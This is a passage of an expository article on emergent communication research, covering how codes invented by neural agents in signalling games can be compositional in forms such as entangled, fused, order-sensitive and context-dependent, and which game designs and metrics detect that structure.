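# Detecting compositional structure that standard metrics miss in the codes of artificial agents

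## What composition means in an agent code, and the forms it can take

Emergent communication is a field of artificial intelligence research in which agents, usually small neural networks, invent a code while learning to cooperate. The symbols they can send mean nothing at first. The agents earn a reward for succeeding at a shared task that one of them cannot do without information another has, and over many rounds the symbols acquire a use. The method comes from computer simulations of how human language evolved. Deep learning researchers took it up around 2016, and *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) surveys roughly ten years of their results.

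Much of that work asks whether the invented codes are compositional, meaning that the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts, as the meaning of a sentence depends on its words. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, note that researchers expect compositional codes to cover combinations of properties the agents have never met and to be quicker for new agents to learn, but they question both expectations. Researchers usually test for compositionality by computing a score. Most of these scores measure how closely a code matches each property with one symbol, but a code can follow strict rules without having that form. Judging an unfamiliar code therefore requires knowing what other rules it could follow.

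### The signalling game

The standard setting is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender observes a state and sends a message. A receiver, who cannot see the state, acts on the message alone, and both get a reward if the act suits the state. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) writes the game as a tuple ⟨S, M, A, P, σ, ρ, u⟩, where S, M and A are the sets of states, messages and acts, P is a probability distribution over the states, σ is the sender's rule from states to messages, ρ is the receiver's rule from messages to acts (both rules may involve chance), and u is a payoff that depends on the state and the act. The payoff does not depend on the message, so any code that works is as good as any other.

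The smallest version of the game has two equally likely states, two messages and two acts, and the players earn 1 if the act matches the state. Two codes solve it perfectly, one that uses message 0 for state 0 and message 1 for state 1, and one that swaps the messages. Chance early successes determine which code a pair of learners reaches. In the simplest learning model, the sender has an urn of balls for each state and the receiver has one for each message. Each player draws a ball at random to choose a message or an act, and after a success adds another ball of the same kind to that urn, which makes the same choice more likely next time.

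Games with neural networks keep this plan, but the states are objects with several attributes and the messages are sequences of symbols. An attribute is a property that varies across situations, such as colour, and a value is one setting of it, such as blue. The receiver has to use the message either to pick the object from a set of candidates (a referential game) or to rebuild it (a reconstruction game).

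An analyst looking for structure in the messages needs something structured to compare them with. The sender may see only the pixels of an image of a blue circle, but whoever generated the image knows that it came from the pair (blue, circle). In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) call this pair the derivation. They ignore the pixels and the receiver and treat the code as a function f from derivations to messages, so f((blue, circle)) = hi fully describes what the sender does with blue circles. Derivations can nest, as in (large, (blue, circle)).

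The drawback of this simplification is that the derivation comes from the analyst. The sender never sees it, and nothing forces a network to divide images into colour and shape. Bailey and colleagues point out that for more realistic images, there may be no single objective set of concepts to divide them into.

### The principle of compositionality

The principle of compositionality states that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the two observations that the principle's proponents rely on. People understand sentences they have never encountered, and people who understand some sentences tend to understand others that recombine the same parts. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".

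For agent codes Korbak and colleagues, following the logician Richard Montague, write the principle as an equation:

f((a, b)) = f(a) ∘ f(b)

The message for the pair (a, b) is f((a, b)) = f(a) ∘ f(b), where f(a) and f(b) are the contributions of a and b, and ∘ is the composition function, the rule that combines them. If f(blue) = h and f(circle) = i, and ∘ means writing one after the other, then f((blue, circle)) = hi. In most games the sender never sends a message for blue alone, so the analyst has to infer f(blue) from the messages for whole objects.

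The equation maps situations to messages, as the sender does, while the principle in words maps expressions to meanings, as the receiver does. In an error-free code the two mappings are inverses, but a regular mapping does not guarantee that the receiver uses the regularity. In an example from Freeborn, two senders report whether a professor is wearing a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender signals whether it is a dress or a suit, and the other signals whether it is red or blue. This mapping is highly regular, yet receivers in the standard models learn an act for each pair of signals as if the pair were one indivisible sign. When such a receiver loses its information about one signal, it also loses its information about the other. Freeborn takes this argument from the philosopher Travis LaCroix and agrees that these receivers have learnt no composition.

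### Trivial and non-trivial composition

Suppose the meaning of an expression is a set of objects. "Blue" stands for all blue things, "circle" for all circles, and "blue circle" for everything in both sets. Composition is trivial when, as here, the meaning of the whole is the intersection of the meanings of its parts. Composition by any more complex rule is non-trivial.

To interpret "biggest apple", one has to take the apples first and then find the largest among them. Intersection cannot do this, because there is no set of biggest things for the apples to overlap with. "Good cook" cannot work by intersection either, because a person can be good at cooking and bad at climbing, so "good" does not pick out one set of people. *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) gives a test for such cases. If Jakub is a skillful rock climber and a cook, it does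 not follow that he is a skillful cook, as it would if "skillful" contributed a set of its own, independent of the noun. The paper also argues that a language cannot have function words, such as determiners and auxiliaries, without non-trivial composition.

Both kinds of composition may occur in animals. On one analysis that Steinert-Threlkeld reports, a titi monkey's A call signals a serious alert away from the ground, its B call signals that something noteworthy is happening, and a sequence of calls means the conjunction of its members' meanings, which is trivial composition. Campbell's monkeys have a call *hok* for eagles and a call *krak* for a general alert, and they attach what looks like a suffix, *-oo*, to either. The suffix weakens the alarm by modifying the call it is attached to, and has no content of its own to intersect with that call's.

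### Other rules than one symbol per value

Korbak and colleagues built nine codes by hand to test the usual scores, and most of the sample messages below are theirs. In their trivial code, a blue square is hf, a blue circle hi, a green square jf and a green circle ji, so h means blue, j green, f square and i circle. At the other extreme, they made a holistic code by drawing a different message at random for each object, and the same four objects became ia, hj, gc and hg. Each of these messages has meaning only as a whole, so a user has to memorise the list. Several other kinds of code follow rules but do not use one symbol per value.

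In an order-sensitive code, a symbol's meaning depends on its position. Suppose blue square is dd, blue circle da, yellow square ad and yellow circle aa. At the front, d means blue and a means yellow; at the back, d means square and a means circle. Reversing da gives a different object, so order must matter to the operation ∘, and Korbak and colleagues count the code as non-trivial for that reason. The case is borderline because it depends on what counts as a unit. Kharitonov and Baroni leave open whether a unit is a character or a character bound to a position, and their own model of a plainly compositional code uses the same set of numbers in both positions. If the unit is "d at the front", its meaning is the set of blue things, and the meaning of a whole message is the intersection of its units' meanings.

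Negation introduces a symbol that operates on another symbol. In the sample code there are only two shapes, box and circle, and the sender has a word for just one of them. A blue box is ax and a blue circle is a!x, while a red box is bx and a red circle is b!x. So x means "box", !x means "not a box", and the exclamation mark cannot refer to a set of objects by itself. This is fairly weak evidence for an operator, because the mark occurs only in front of x. An analyst could equally well treat !x as a two-character word for circle and call the whole code trivial. The evidence is good only when a symbol attaches to several others and has the same effect on each, as *-oo* does with *hok* and *krak*. Function words in human languages easily meet this condition.

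In a context-dependent code, what the sender says depends on what the receiver needs. The derivation has an extra layer, such as (shape, (blue, square)) when the receiver needs only the shape. For a blue square, the sender sends e if colour matters, c if shape matters and ec if both do. For a blue circle, the corresponding messages are e, h and eh. Each symbol keeps its meaning, and the receiver's needs determine which symbols the sender leaves out. An analyst who did not know those needs would see three different messages for the same blue square and might attribute the difference to synonyms or noise.

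"Good cook" depends on context in another sense, because "cook" changes what "good" contributes. This effect is more common than it looks. Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Understanding "Compositionality" in Research on Language Emergence*, find it even in the standard example of a colour adjective with a noun, because "red" does not pick out quite the same thing in "red apple" and "red brick".

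In a fused code, one unit stands for two attributes together. The ending *-amos* in Spanish *hablamos*, "we speak", marks both the first person and the plural, and can't be split into a piece for each. An agent code for objects that vary in colour, shape and size might fuse shape and size. Suppose a means blue and b means red, while k means large circle, m small circle, p large square and q small square. A large blue circle is then ak, a small blue square aq and a small red circle bm. Someone who learns the symbol for green from a single message can predict the message for any other green circle or square, but can't predict the symbol for a small triangle without having seen it, because shape and size have no separate symbols. Fusion comes in degrees, and a code that fused every attribute would be holistic. Kharitonov and Baroni report that earlier work by Kottur and colleagues classed codes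 with single symbols for several input elements as non-compositional, which hides the part of the code that follows a rule.

### The entangled code

In an entangled code each symbol depends on several attributes at once, and does so by rule. The example that researchers have used most comes from Kharitonov and Baroni. Number the n colours from 0 to n − 1, and the n shapes likewise. An object with colour c and shape s gets the message

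first symbol = (c − s) mod n
second symbol = (c + s) mod n

where "mod n" means that the numbers wrap round as on a clock face. With n = 5, the sum 4 + 3 = 7 becomes 2, and the difference 0 − 1 becomes 4. Kharitonov and Baroni used n = 31. Without the wrapping, the message is simply the pair (c − s, c + s). Korbak and colleagues call this unwrapped version "rotated", because it amounts to plotting colour against shape and turning the axes by 45 degrees, and they add a constant to the first symbol to keep it from going negative.

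For n = 5, let the colours be blue (0), green (1), gold (2), yellow (3) and red (4), and the shapes square (0), circle (1), ellipse (2), triangle (3) and rectangle (4). Some of the 25 messages, without the added constant, are these:

| Object | Colour, shape | Wrapped message | Unwrapped message |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue square | 0, 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| blue circle | 0, 1 | 4 1 | −1 1 |
| green square | 1, 0 | 1 1 | 1 1 |
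| green circle | 1, 1 | 0 2 | 0 2 |
| gold circle | 2, 1 | 1 3 | 1 3 |
| green rectangle | 1, 4 | 2 0 | −3 5 |
| red triangle | 4, 3 | 1 2 | 1 7 |
| yellow rectangle | 3, 4 | 4 2 | −1 7 |

Decoding either the colour c or the shape s requires both symbols. Adding them cancels the shape, since (c − s) + (c + s) = 2c, and subtracting the first from the second cancels the colour, leaving 2s. Halving these results gives c and s in the unwrapped code, but the wrapped code requires halving modulo n, which works only if n is odd. For n = 5, halving means multiplying by 3, because 2 × 3 = 6 wraps to 1. In the message 1 2, for example, the symbols add up to 3, and 3 × 3 = 9 wraps to 4, which is red. Their difference is 1, and 1 × 3 = 3, which is triangle.

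If n is even, the wrapped code is ambiguous, because raising both colour and shape by n/2 leaves the message unchanged. This matters to anyone copying the example from Korbak and colleagues, who print the rule with modulus 10. Under that rule, the objects (0, 0) and (5, 5) would both get the message 0 0. Their sample messages avoid the ambiguity because they use only five values of each attribute. With so few values, though, the wrapping has no real effect, and the messages are those of the unwrapped code with the symbols renamed.

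Wrapping also changes how much a single symbol reveals. In the wrapped code, a first symbol of 1 fits the green square, the gold circle, the yellow ellipse, the red triangle and the blue rectangle. The symbol cuts the 25 candidates to five, but each colour and each shape occurs once among them, so it carries no information about colour or shape taken separately. In the unwrapped code, a symbol at the edge of its range can reveal both, because a second symbol of 0 can only mean the blue square and one of 8 can only mean the red rectangle.

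Freeborn holds that in compositional languages generally, a person who understands only some of the parts still learns something. Someone who catches "red" but misses the noun knows at least that the professor is not in blue. In the wrapped code, catching only one of the two symbols gives a reader no comparable information.

The wrapped code looks like a holistic one, but two lines of arithmetic generate all 961 of its messages when n is 31. Bailey and colleagues at one point describe a highly entangled language as one in which the meaning of a message must be memorised, which is true of a holistic code but not of the wrapped one.

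### Entangled with respect to what?

The code above is entangled with respect to colour and shape. The same messages form a trivially compositional code if we describe each object by its difference, c − s, and its sum, c + s, both modulo n. The red triangle then has difference 1 and sum 2, and its message is 1 2, with one symbol for each value. Under this description, a code that names colour and then shape is entangled, because each colour depends on both the sum and the difference.

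Kharitonov and Baroni showed that this symmetry makes a practical difference to learners. They fixed the sender's code by hand, in a plain version (colour value, then shape value) and in the wrapped entangled version, and trained recurrent neural networks as receivers on four fifths of the 961 combinations. When the task was to recover the two original values, receivers of one standard type (LSTM) got 97% of the remaining combinations right from the plain code and 8% from the entangled code. When the task was to output the difference and the sum, they got 6% right from the plain code and 97% from the entangled one. Training took about 5 passes through the data when code and task matched and about 20 when they did not. A third task asked for other linear mixtures of the two values, and receivers failed on new combinations with either code. These are toy codes that no agent invented, but their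 advantage here is that only the fit between code and task varied.

A proof by Steinert-Threlkeld also leads to this conclusion. Suppose agents communicate without error about a fixed set of states, using messages of fixed length. If each symbol in a given position means the set of all states whose messages have that symbol there, then every message means exactly the intersection of its symbols' meanings. In the wrapped code, for example, a first symbol of 1 means the five objects listed earlier, and a second symbol of 2 means the blue ellipse, the green circle, the gold square, the yellow rectangle and the red triangle. Only the red triangle is in both sets, and its message is 1 2.

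Under the literal definition, the wrapped code is trivially compositional. So is a holistic code, because the proof requires only that no two states share a message. The definition separates codes only if we also restrict the sets that a symbol may stand for. An analyst would have listed "all blue objects" in advance. The five objects whose first symbol is 1 form a set that follows from a formula in colour and shape, while no such rule gives the corresponding set in a holistic code. Korbak and colleagues treat colour and shape as the basic concepts when they classify the entangled code as non-trivially compositional, and the classification depends on that choice.

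Anyone who judges whether a code is compositional should name the attributes they are judging it against, and Bailey and colleagues cite earlier work with the same requirement. This is important when the sender sees images, because a network may rely on features that people do not perceive. A code with one symbol for each of those features could look entangled, or worse, to an analyst who compares it with colour and shape.

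### A dispute over the word

Researchers disagree about how many of these codes count as compositional. Kharitonov and Baroni find the standard definition too general to be useful, since it covers even their entangled code, which they intuitively would not call compositional. They use a narrower definition, naïve compositionality, which requires each symbol to refer to exactly one input element, regardless of the symbols around it. They concede that this definition fails when meanings combine in ways other than being listed together, as they often do in natural language.

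Korbak and colleagues take the broad view and call a code compositional if it satisfies the equation, whether ∘ is intersection or something more complicated. Bailey and colleagues call this definition unconventional, which is a fair description of usage in the field. Many of the authors they survey either quote the traditional principle or define a compositional language more loosely, as one that expresses complex meanings by arranging simpler units of meaning. Bailey and colleagues also object that the broad definition admits languages whose words can be interpreted only as part of a complete message, and even languages whose symbols have no inherent meaning.

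Formal semantics usually takes the broad view of composition. Montague's version of the principle of compositionality requires a function from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole, and the basic principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, does not restrict the kind of function. Stronger versions do, such as the claim that combining two expressions always amounts to conjunction, but their defenders have to argue for them separately.

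The worry behind the complaint is still sound, because if ∘ can be any function, every code counts as compositional, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Semanticists avoid this result by requiring a theory to fit independent evidence about syntax and meaning. Speakers of a natural language supply plenty of this evidence, but an agent code has no speakers to ask, so the analyst has to impose the restriction by choosing a derivation and a limited class of composition functions.

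Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi trace how "compositionality" came to have more than one meaning. Tradition credits the principle to Gottlob Frege, but he explicitly formulated a nearly opposite one, contextuality, which holds that we should never ask what a word means in isolation, only what it means in a proposition. Philosophers of language went on to use "compositionality" for the way a hearer gets from the meanings of words to the meaning of a sentence. Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi call this the level of meaning, where compositionality contrasts with contextuality. Researchers of language evolution applied the term to the signals themselves and asked whether a complex signal has parts that account for what it means. This is the level of form, where compositionality contrasts with holism.

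An expression can be compositional in form but less so in meaning, or the reverse. The past tense "was" is holistic in form, since no part of it marks the verb and no part marks the tense, but its meaning combines "be" and past time in a fairly ordinary way. The form of "red brick" is regular, but the meaning of "red" shifts with the noun. Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi conclude that compositionality is an idealisation that fits some structures of a language and not others. They suggest a broader notion, systematicity, which is the capacity to build complex expressions in a consistent and predictable way. Systematicity is a more useful starting point for analysing an unknown code, because the analyst does not have to assume that the parts will look like words.

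### Systematic and interpretable

A code is systematic if it follows rules that extend to new combinations of known parts. The trivial, order-sensitive and entangled codes are all systematic. The fused code is systematic only for colour, and the holistic code is not systematic.

This definition does not require a high score on a compositionality measure. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2020) found that agents given a large enough range of inputs develop codes that can refer to combinations they have never met, and that this ability does not correlate with the codes' scores on the compositionality measures used. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the codes may have had a kind of composition that the measures do not register, or that the task may not have required composition. The measures were still informative,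 since new learners picked up the higher-scoring codes more easily, even when the learners' architecture differed from that of the original agents.

A code is interpretable if a specified reader with specified tools can work out what new messages mean. A person with a pencil and the formula for the wrapped code can decode 1 2 in a few seconds. With only twenty messages and the matching objects, the same person could easily look for an hour and see no pattern. A holistic code has no formula that would help, and a dictionary covers only the messages already in it, so a new message stays unreadable until someone finds out what it refers to.

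Interpretability in this sense requires a systematic code, at least for the part of the meaning that the reader recovers, but systematicity does not guarantee interpretability. Bailey and colleagues note that neural networks can learn compositional functions that people cannot understand. A code built on such a function would extend to new cases even if no one could follow it. Kharitonov and Baroni suspect that the field's attachment to composition may come from a human-centric bias, and they would rather aim directly at properties such as fast learning and generalisation. That is reasonable if the agents only have to understand each other. A person who supervises them also needs to read their messages, and evidence that the agents can handle new combinations does not show that the supervisor can understand those combinations.

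## Choosing a game in which non-trivial composition can arise

The game limits which of these codes the agents can develop. Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues list, 31 use some form of referential or reconstruction game. In the simplest versions, the target is an object with a value for every attribute, and the sender does best by conveying all of them. Agents in such a game may develop a trivial, an entangled or a holistic code, but their task doesn't require a word like "biggest". This limit extends even to the wrapped code, which counts as trivially compositional under Steinert-Threlkeld's proof.

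### Why fixed states allow only intersection

The proof rests on three assumptions that many models share:

1. The agents communicate about a fixed set of states.
2. Communication is optimal when the receiver always identifies the true state.
3. Every message is a sequence of the same length, with a fixed set of signals for each position.

Let f be the sender's rule from states to messages and g the receiver's rule from messages to states. Under the second assumption, optimal agents satisfy g(f(x)) = x for every state x. As before, the meaning of a signal in a given position is the set of all states whose messages have that signal in that position. The claim is that the receiver interprets every message by intersecting these sets.

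Suppose the sender uses message m for state x. Then x belongs to the meaning of every signal in m, so x is in the intersection. If some other state y were also in the intersection, the message for y would agree with m in every position. Since all messages have the same length, y's message would be m itself. But g returns only one state for m, so it would be wrong for either x or y, which contradicts the assumption that communication is optimal. The intersection therefore contains only x.

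Steinert-Threlkeld applies this to three well-known models that otherwise have little in common. In one, evolving populations name an object and an action. In another, two senders each report half of the information about a state. In the third, neural networks tell each other who should do what at which landmark. Letting the agents choose at random makes no difference, because agents who never fail must put all their probability on one state.

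In a game that meets all three assumptions, anything that looks like an operator can be described equally well as the name of a set of states, so the game can't show that the agents have an operator. To get evidence of one, the experimenter has to drop at least one assumption.

### A game whose objects change every round

Steinert-Threlkeld gives up the first. In his Extremity Game, objects vary in gradable properties such as size and lightness, and each round has a new set of objects, called the context. Every object in the context must have the highest or lowest degree of some property. *Paying Attention to Function Words* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) specifies 2n objects for n properties. There are also 2n extremes, so each object holds exactly one, barring ties. With two properties, the objects might be four circles, one the largest, one the smallest, one the lightest and one the darkest.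 The largest circle in one round may be the darkest in another, and then it needs a different message.

The sender sees all the objects, with the target listed first. The receiver sees the same objects in random order and must pick the target. A message has two slots, with n possible signals for the first and two for the second. This is just enough for a code that names a property and then adds "most" or "least". Composition in that code would be non-trivial, because the receiver can't tell which object "most" refers to without knowing the property and the context.

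Both players are neural networks that learn through REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes rewarded choices more probable. Steinert-Threlkeld tried two receivers. The basic one takes in the context and both signals together. The attentional one first uses the context and the first signal to choose a property. It then picks an object using only the second signal and the objects' values for that property. He ran each receiver ten times with one, two and three properties, and tested the trained pairs on 5,000 new rounds.

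The two receivers had similar success rates. With one or two properties, both averaged between 96% and 99%. With three, the basic receiver averaged 73% and the attentional one 70%, compared with about 17% for guessing. Many of the attentional runs ended near 88%, while others got stuck at much lower rates.

The codes were very different. In the attentional runs that Steinert-Threlkeld presents, the first signal names the property and the second marks highest or lowest in the same way for every property. He interprets the first as a content word and the second as a function word. He supports this division with example runs with two and three properties. He does not say how many runs produced it, and the poor performance of some runs with three properties suggests that it was not reliable there.

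This division never appeared with the basic receiver. The messages for the highest and lowest objects on the same property always differed in both slots, possibly because those two objects tend to lie far apart in the input and very different messages help the receiver separate them.

With two properties, that description almost fixes the code. Only four messages exist, so a successful code must use 00 for largest, 11 for smallest, 01 for lightest and 10 for darkest, apart from renaming signals or swapping slots. The first slot marks highest or lowest, and the property is size if the two signals match and lightness if they differ. This rule is short, but no signal names size or lightness, so an analyst who searched only for content and function words would miss the structure of this small entangled code.

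Varying the context was therefore not enough to produce the division into content and function words. The attentional receiver also had to consider one property at a time, and the game fixed the number of signals in each slot. Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledges that he built in the two syntactic roles and hopes later models will let them emerge.

### Senders that may stay silent

Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms (2020), in *On the Evolution of Compositional Language*, drop the assumption of fixed length. Their state is a black or white dog or cat, and the receiver must produce a picture. In some rounds only the colour matters, in some only the animal, and in others both.

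Two basic senders, A and B, see the whole animal, and each can send signal 0 or 1. An executive sender sees only what the receiver needs and decides whether A, B or both will send a signal. A basic receiver uses the signals to guess a colour and an animal. An executive receiver sees which senders sent signals and decides whether the picture will show the colour, the animal or both. All five agents learn by adding balls to urns, as in the simplest signalling game, and none starts out assigned to colour or animal.

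In the main version, a correct picture earns 1.5 when one property matters and 2 when both do, minus 0.5 for each signal. If one property matters, a success with one signal is therefore worth 1, and a success with two is worth only 0.5. The deduction also applies after a failure, so the players remove balls from the urns they used.

Two senders can solve the game by dividing the properties between them. In the example below, A reports the animal and B the colour, and a dash marks a silent sender.

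| Object | Colour needed | Animal needed | Both needed | Both needed, cross-cutting code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black dog | – 0 | 1 – | 1 0 | 1 0 |
| black cat | – 0 | 0 – | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| white dog | – 1 | 1 – | 1 1 | 0 1 |
| white cat | – 1 | 0 – | 0 1 | 1 1 |

In Barrett and colleagues' game, the same black dog gets one of three messages, depending on what the receiver needs. The code is context-dependent in this way because the executive sender chooses which senders speak. But when both senders speak, their meanings combine by plain intersection. Barrett and colleagues describe the composition they study as closely allied with logical conjunction, so their game is more a source of context-dependent messages than of operators.

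Of 1,000 runs of 100 million rounds each, 97.5% reached nearly perfect signalling. That share fell to 61% when a signal cost 0.3 and to 26% when it cost 0.1. A round counts as a success only if the picture is right and the senders used as few signals as possible, so some of the decline may come from agents who communicated well but used more signals than necessary.

The last column of the table shows what can go wrong. *Hierarchical Models for the Evolution of Compositional Language* (Barrett, Skyrms and Cochran, 2018) describes runs in which B reports the colour but A groups black dogs with white cats, and white dogs with black cats. A's signal alone carries no information about colour or animal. Combined with B's signal, it identifies the animal, because the two signals match for cats and differ for dogs. The basic receiver's partner used the same rule in the Extremity Game. Such agents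 always succeed when the receiver needs the colour or both properties, but only half the time when it needs the animal, so their overall success rate is about 83%.

Barrett and colleagues liken A's signal to the English word "only", which is of little use by itself but has a precise effect in "only child". The comparison is a little generous, because A's signal still stands for a fixed set of objects, and intersecting that set with B's gives the right animal. The code is therefore non-trivial only relative to colour and animal as the basic attributes.

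The receiver's needs determine which attributes count as basic. Four objects divide into two pairs in three ways (by colour, by animal and crosswise), and any two of these divisions together identify the object. Barrett and colleagues report that no division is favoured in a simpler game where both senders always speak and the receiver always needs everything. When the receiver sometimes needs only the colour or only the animal, a crosswise signal doesn't help on its own because it identifies neither. An early version of the game had no signal costs and withheld the reward when the wrong number of senders spoke. About 11% of its runs ended with a crosswise code, compared with 2.2% with a signal cost of 0.5, because costs make the agents unlearn signals that fail on their own.

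### Whether the receiver uses the parts

LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, argues that combining signals is not enough for compositionality, because the meaning of a combination may be unrelated to the meanings of its parts. Putty-nosed monkeys, for example, have one call for eagles and another for leopards, and use the two together to move the group to a new place. LaCroix also doubts that receivers in the standard models use the parts of a message at all, and the linguist Michael Franke shares this doubt.

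Freeborn quantifies the objection with his example of the professor's clothes. If the four outfits are equally likely, a full message carries two bits of information. Suppose a sender forgets "red" and says "rouge" instead, to a receiver who knows no French. A receiver who understood the parts would still learn from "rouge dress" that the professor is wearing a dress, and would lose only one bit. The new word occurs in half of the messages, so the average loss would be half a bit. The standard receiver has one urn for each pair of signals and none for the new pairs, so it learns nothing from "rouge dress" and loses a full bit on average.

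Franke's own remedy is spill-over reinforcement. After a success, the agents strengthen the choice they made and, to a lesser degree, similar choices. They also weaken competing choices, which he calls lateral inhibition. A complex signal AB counts as similar to A and to B, so what an agent has learnt about A and B affects how it uses AB. The sender is then more likely to choose the fitting complex signal for a complex state it has never encountered. Freeborn objects that the modeller has to supply the measure of similarity, and that much of the result depends on it.

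Freeborn offers two receivers of his own. The minimalist receiver has an urn for each single signal. After a success with "red" and "dress", it adds a ball for the red dress to both urns. If it then chose acts in proportion to their balls, it would be right only about half the time, because the "red" urn also holds balls for the red suit and the "dress" urn holds balls for the blue dress. A function that exaggerates the lead of the best-supported act solves this. When a word changes, the receiver loses about half a bit, as it should.

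The generalist receiver keeps a record for every signal and every combination of signals, but it still acts on the whole message. How much information it retains after a change depends on how it treats new words. If it gives every act the same initial weight for any message with a new word, it loses almost a full bit of information. If it assumes that the new word is statistically independent of the rest, it loses about half a bit. The receiver's understanding of the parts of a message therefore depends partly on an assumption that Freeborn chose.

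Critics might also say that both receivers act on the conjunction of the signals. Freeborn accepts this, but replies that what matters is how they get from the signals to the act. That seems right, since any receiver has to settle on one act. He is less convincing when he suggests that both models could learn exclusive disjunction. The minimalist receiver adds up separate support from each signal, and no such sum can yield "cat if the signals match, dog if they differ". This receiver could decode a cross-cutting message into a whole animal, but could not learn to extract only the species.

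Freeborn thinks that the games of Barrett and colleagues and of Steinert-Threlkeld avoid the objection. The case is good for the attentional receiver, because an unfamiliar second signal does not change which property it chooses. It is weaker for the hierarchical receiver, which still has an urn for each pair of signals. When only one sender sends a signal, this receiver draws from one of the two urns that match that signal. Single signals can guide its acts, but only through a rule the modellers supplied.

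### Referring to sets and concepts

When larger networks take images as input, a sender that has to identify one picture can rely on some accidental pattern of pixels. Even if it doesn't, we can't tell from a message about a blue circle whether the agents have a word for blue, because the target is also a circle. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, address both problems by asking the sender to describe what several pictures have in common.

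They compared three games. In the reference game, all the targets are copies of one picture. In the set reference game, the targets are different pictures that fit one concept, such as red triangles, and the sender and receiver see the same pictures. In the concept game, the sender and receiver see different examples of the concept, so no detail of a particular picture can help. The receiver judges each of its pictures separately as a target or a distractor.

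When the games use coloured shapes, the reference game has 30 concepts, one for each combination of five shapes and six colours. The other two games have 312, including "blue", "blue or rectangle" and concepts with negation. Each round has ten targets and ten distractors. Messages have up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 14, matching the maximum length and vocabulary size of the formulas that define the concepts. Mu and Goodman held back a fifth of the concepts for testing and trained five pairs of agents per game.

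| Game | Accuracy, familiar concepts | Accuracy, new concepts | Entropy of messages for a concept | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 97% | 98% | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| Set reference | 92% | 87% | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| Concept | 88% | 75% | 2.4 | 0.66 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The entropy measures how unpredictable the message is when the concept is known. Adjusted mutual information measures how closely messages and concepts correspond, from 0 for a chance match to 1 for a perfect one. In the concept game, senders nearly always described red triangles with the same string, one *d* followed by four *e*'s, while reference senders used many different strings. In a second experiment, with photographs of bird species, the games ranked in the same order but differed less, with adjusted mutual information of 0.05, 0.17 and 0.26.

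These two measures show that a code is consistent, but not that it is compositional, because a holistic code with one fixed string per concept would get perfect scores on both. Accuracy on new concepts is better evidence that the agents learnt something systematic, though the reference agents also did well on new combinations.

The reference agents dealt with far fewer concepts, which complicates the comparison. Mu and Goodman also tested agents on games they had not trained for, which puts all three groups on the same 30 concepts. In reference rounds, agents trained on the set reference game reached 91% accuracy and agents trained on the concept game reached 83%. Their messages also corresponded to the concepts much better than those of the reference agents (0.43 and 0.60, against 0.04). Reference agents reached 56% accuracy in set reference rounds and 50% in concept rounds, even when the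 concepts were the familiar combinations of colour and shape. Their messages evidently conveyed something about particular pictures that did not carry over to other members of the category.

Topographic similarity is a standard score for whether similar meanings get similar messages. In reference rounds, it was 0.00 for the reference agents, 0.42 for the set reference agents and 0.63 for the concept agents. On the full range of concepts, including those with "or" and "not", it was only 0.12 for the set reference agents and 0.09 for the concept agents. The agents still handled new concepts well above chance, although those scores alone would suggest almost no structure. Mu and Goodman therefore developed ACRe, a method that tries to learn how the messages for simple concepts combine into messages for complex ones, and used it to find partial structure.

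### Variation, need and controls

To find operators, an experimenter has to vary something that changes the right message for the same object. In the Extremity Game this is the set of competing objects, and in Mu and Goodman's games it is the target's category. Adding more colours and shapes does not remove the first assumption of the proof. The number of signals also has to be small. Bailey and colleagues conclude that composition clearly requires fewer symbols than meanings, and Steinert-Threlkeld (2018), in *Function Words and Context Variability*, proposes that function words help when a limited vocabulary has to be used in changing contexts.

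The receiver should sometimes need only part of the information. Single attributes are then worth communicating separately, and the analyst can observe a message for "blue" directly instead of inferring it from messages about blue circles. But this also discourages entangled codes. A researcher who wants entangled codes, perhaps to test a measure on codes that agents invented themselves, would do better with a game in which the receiver always needs all the information.

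A control condition can show that structure came from the game only if it keeps the networks, symbols, message length and amount of training the same and removes only the proposed cause. Mu and Goodman did this by varying the number of targets. More targets went with higher topographic similarity in both the set reference game and the concept game, on both sets of images. With shapes, the effect was stronger in the concept game (a rank correlation of 0.75) than in the set reference game (0.39). Barrett and colleagues varied the cost of a signal in the same way. The Extremity Game lacks a comparable control. Training the attentional receiver on a single fixed context would show how much of the division into content and function words comes from the receiver alone.

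Features of the training set-up also need controls. Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* that compositional communication requires inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others, in both the training method and the data. They also prove that composition can arise spontaneously when the channel between the agents is noisy, so the noise level must be the same in both conditions.

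The number of runs also matters, because identical settings can lead to different codes. If cross-cutting codes arise in 2.2% of runs, an experimenter who trains ten pairs has about a 20% chance of seeing at least one. If they arise in 11% of runs, the chance is about 70%. Reports should give the number of runs that produced each kind of code as well as the average success rate, because very different codes can have nearly the same average.

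## Checking the standard scores against codes built by hand

Bailey and colleagues tabulate the measures used in 35 studies, 26 of which report topographic similarity (topsim). Such a score is hard to interpret by itself because nobody knows in advance what rules an agent's code follows. To solve this, researchers can first score codes they write themselves, some with known rules and some with none.

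### Five scores and the codes they suit

Topsim compares objects in pairs. For each pair, the analyst measures how far apart the two meanings are and how far apart the two messages are:

topsim = Spearman's rank correlation between the meaning distances and the message distances

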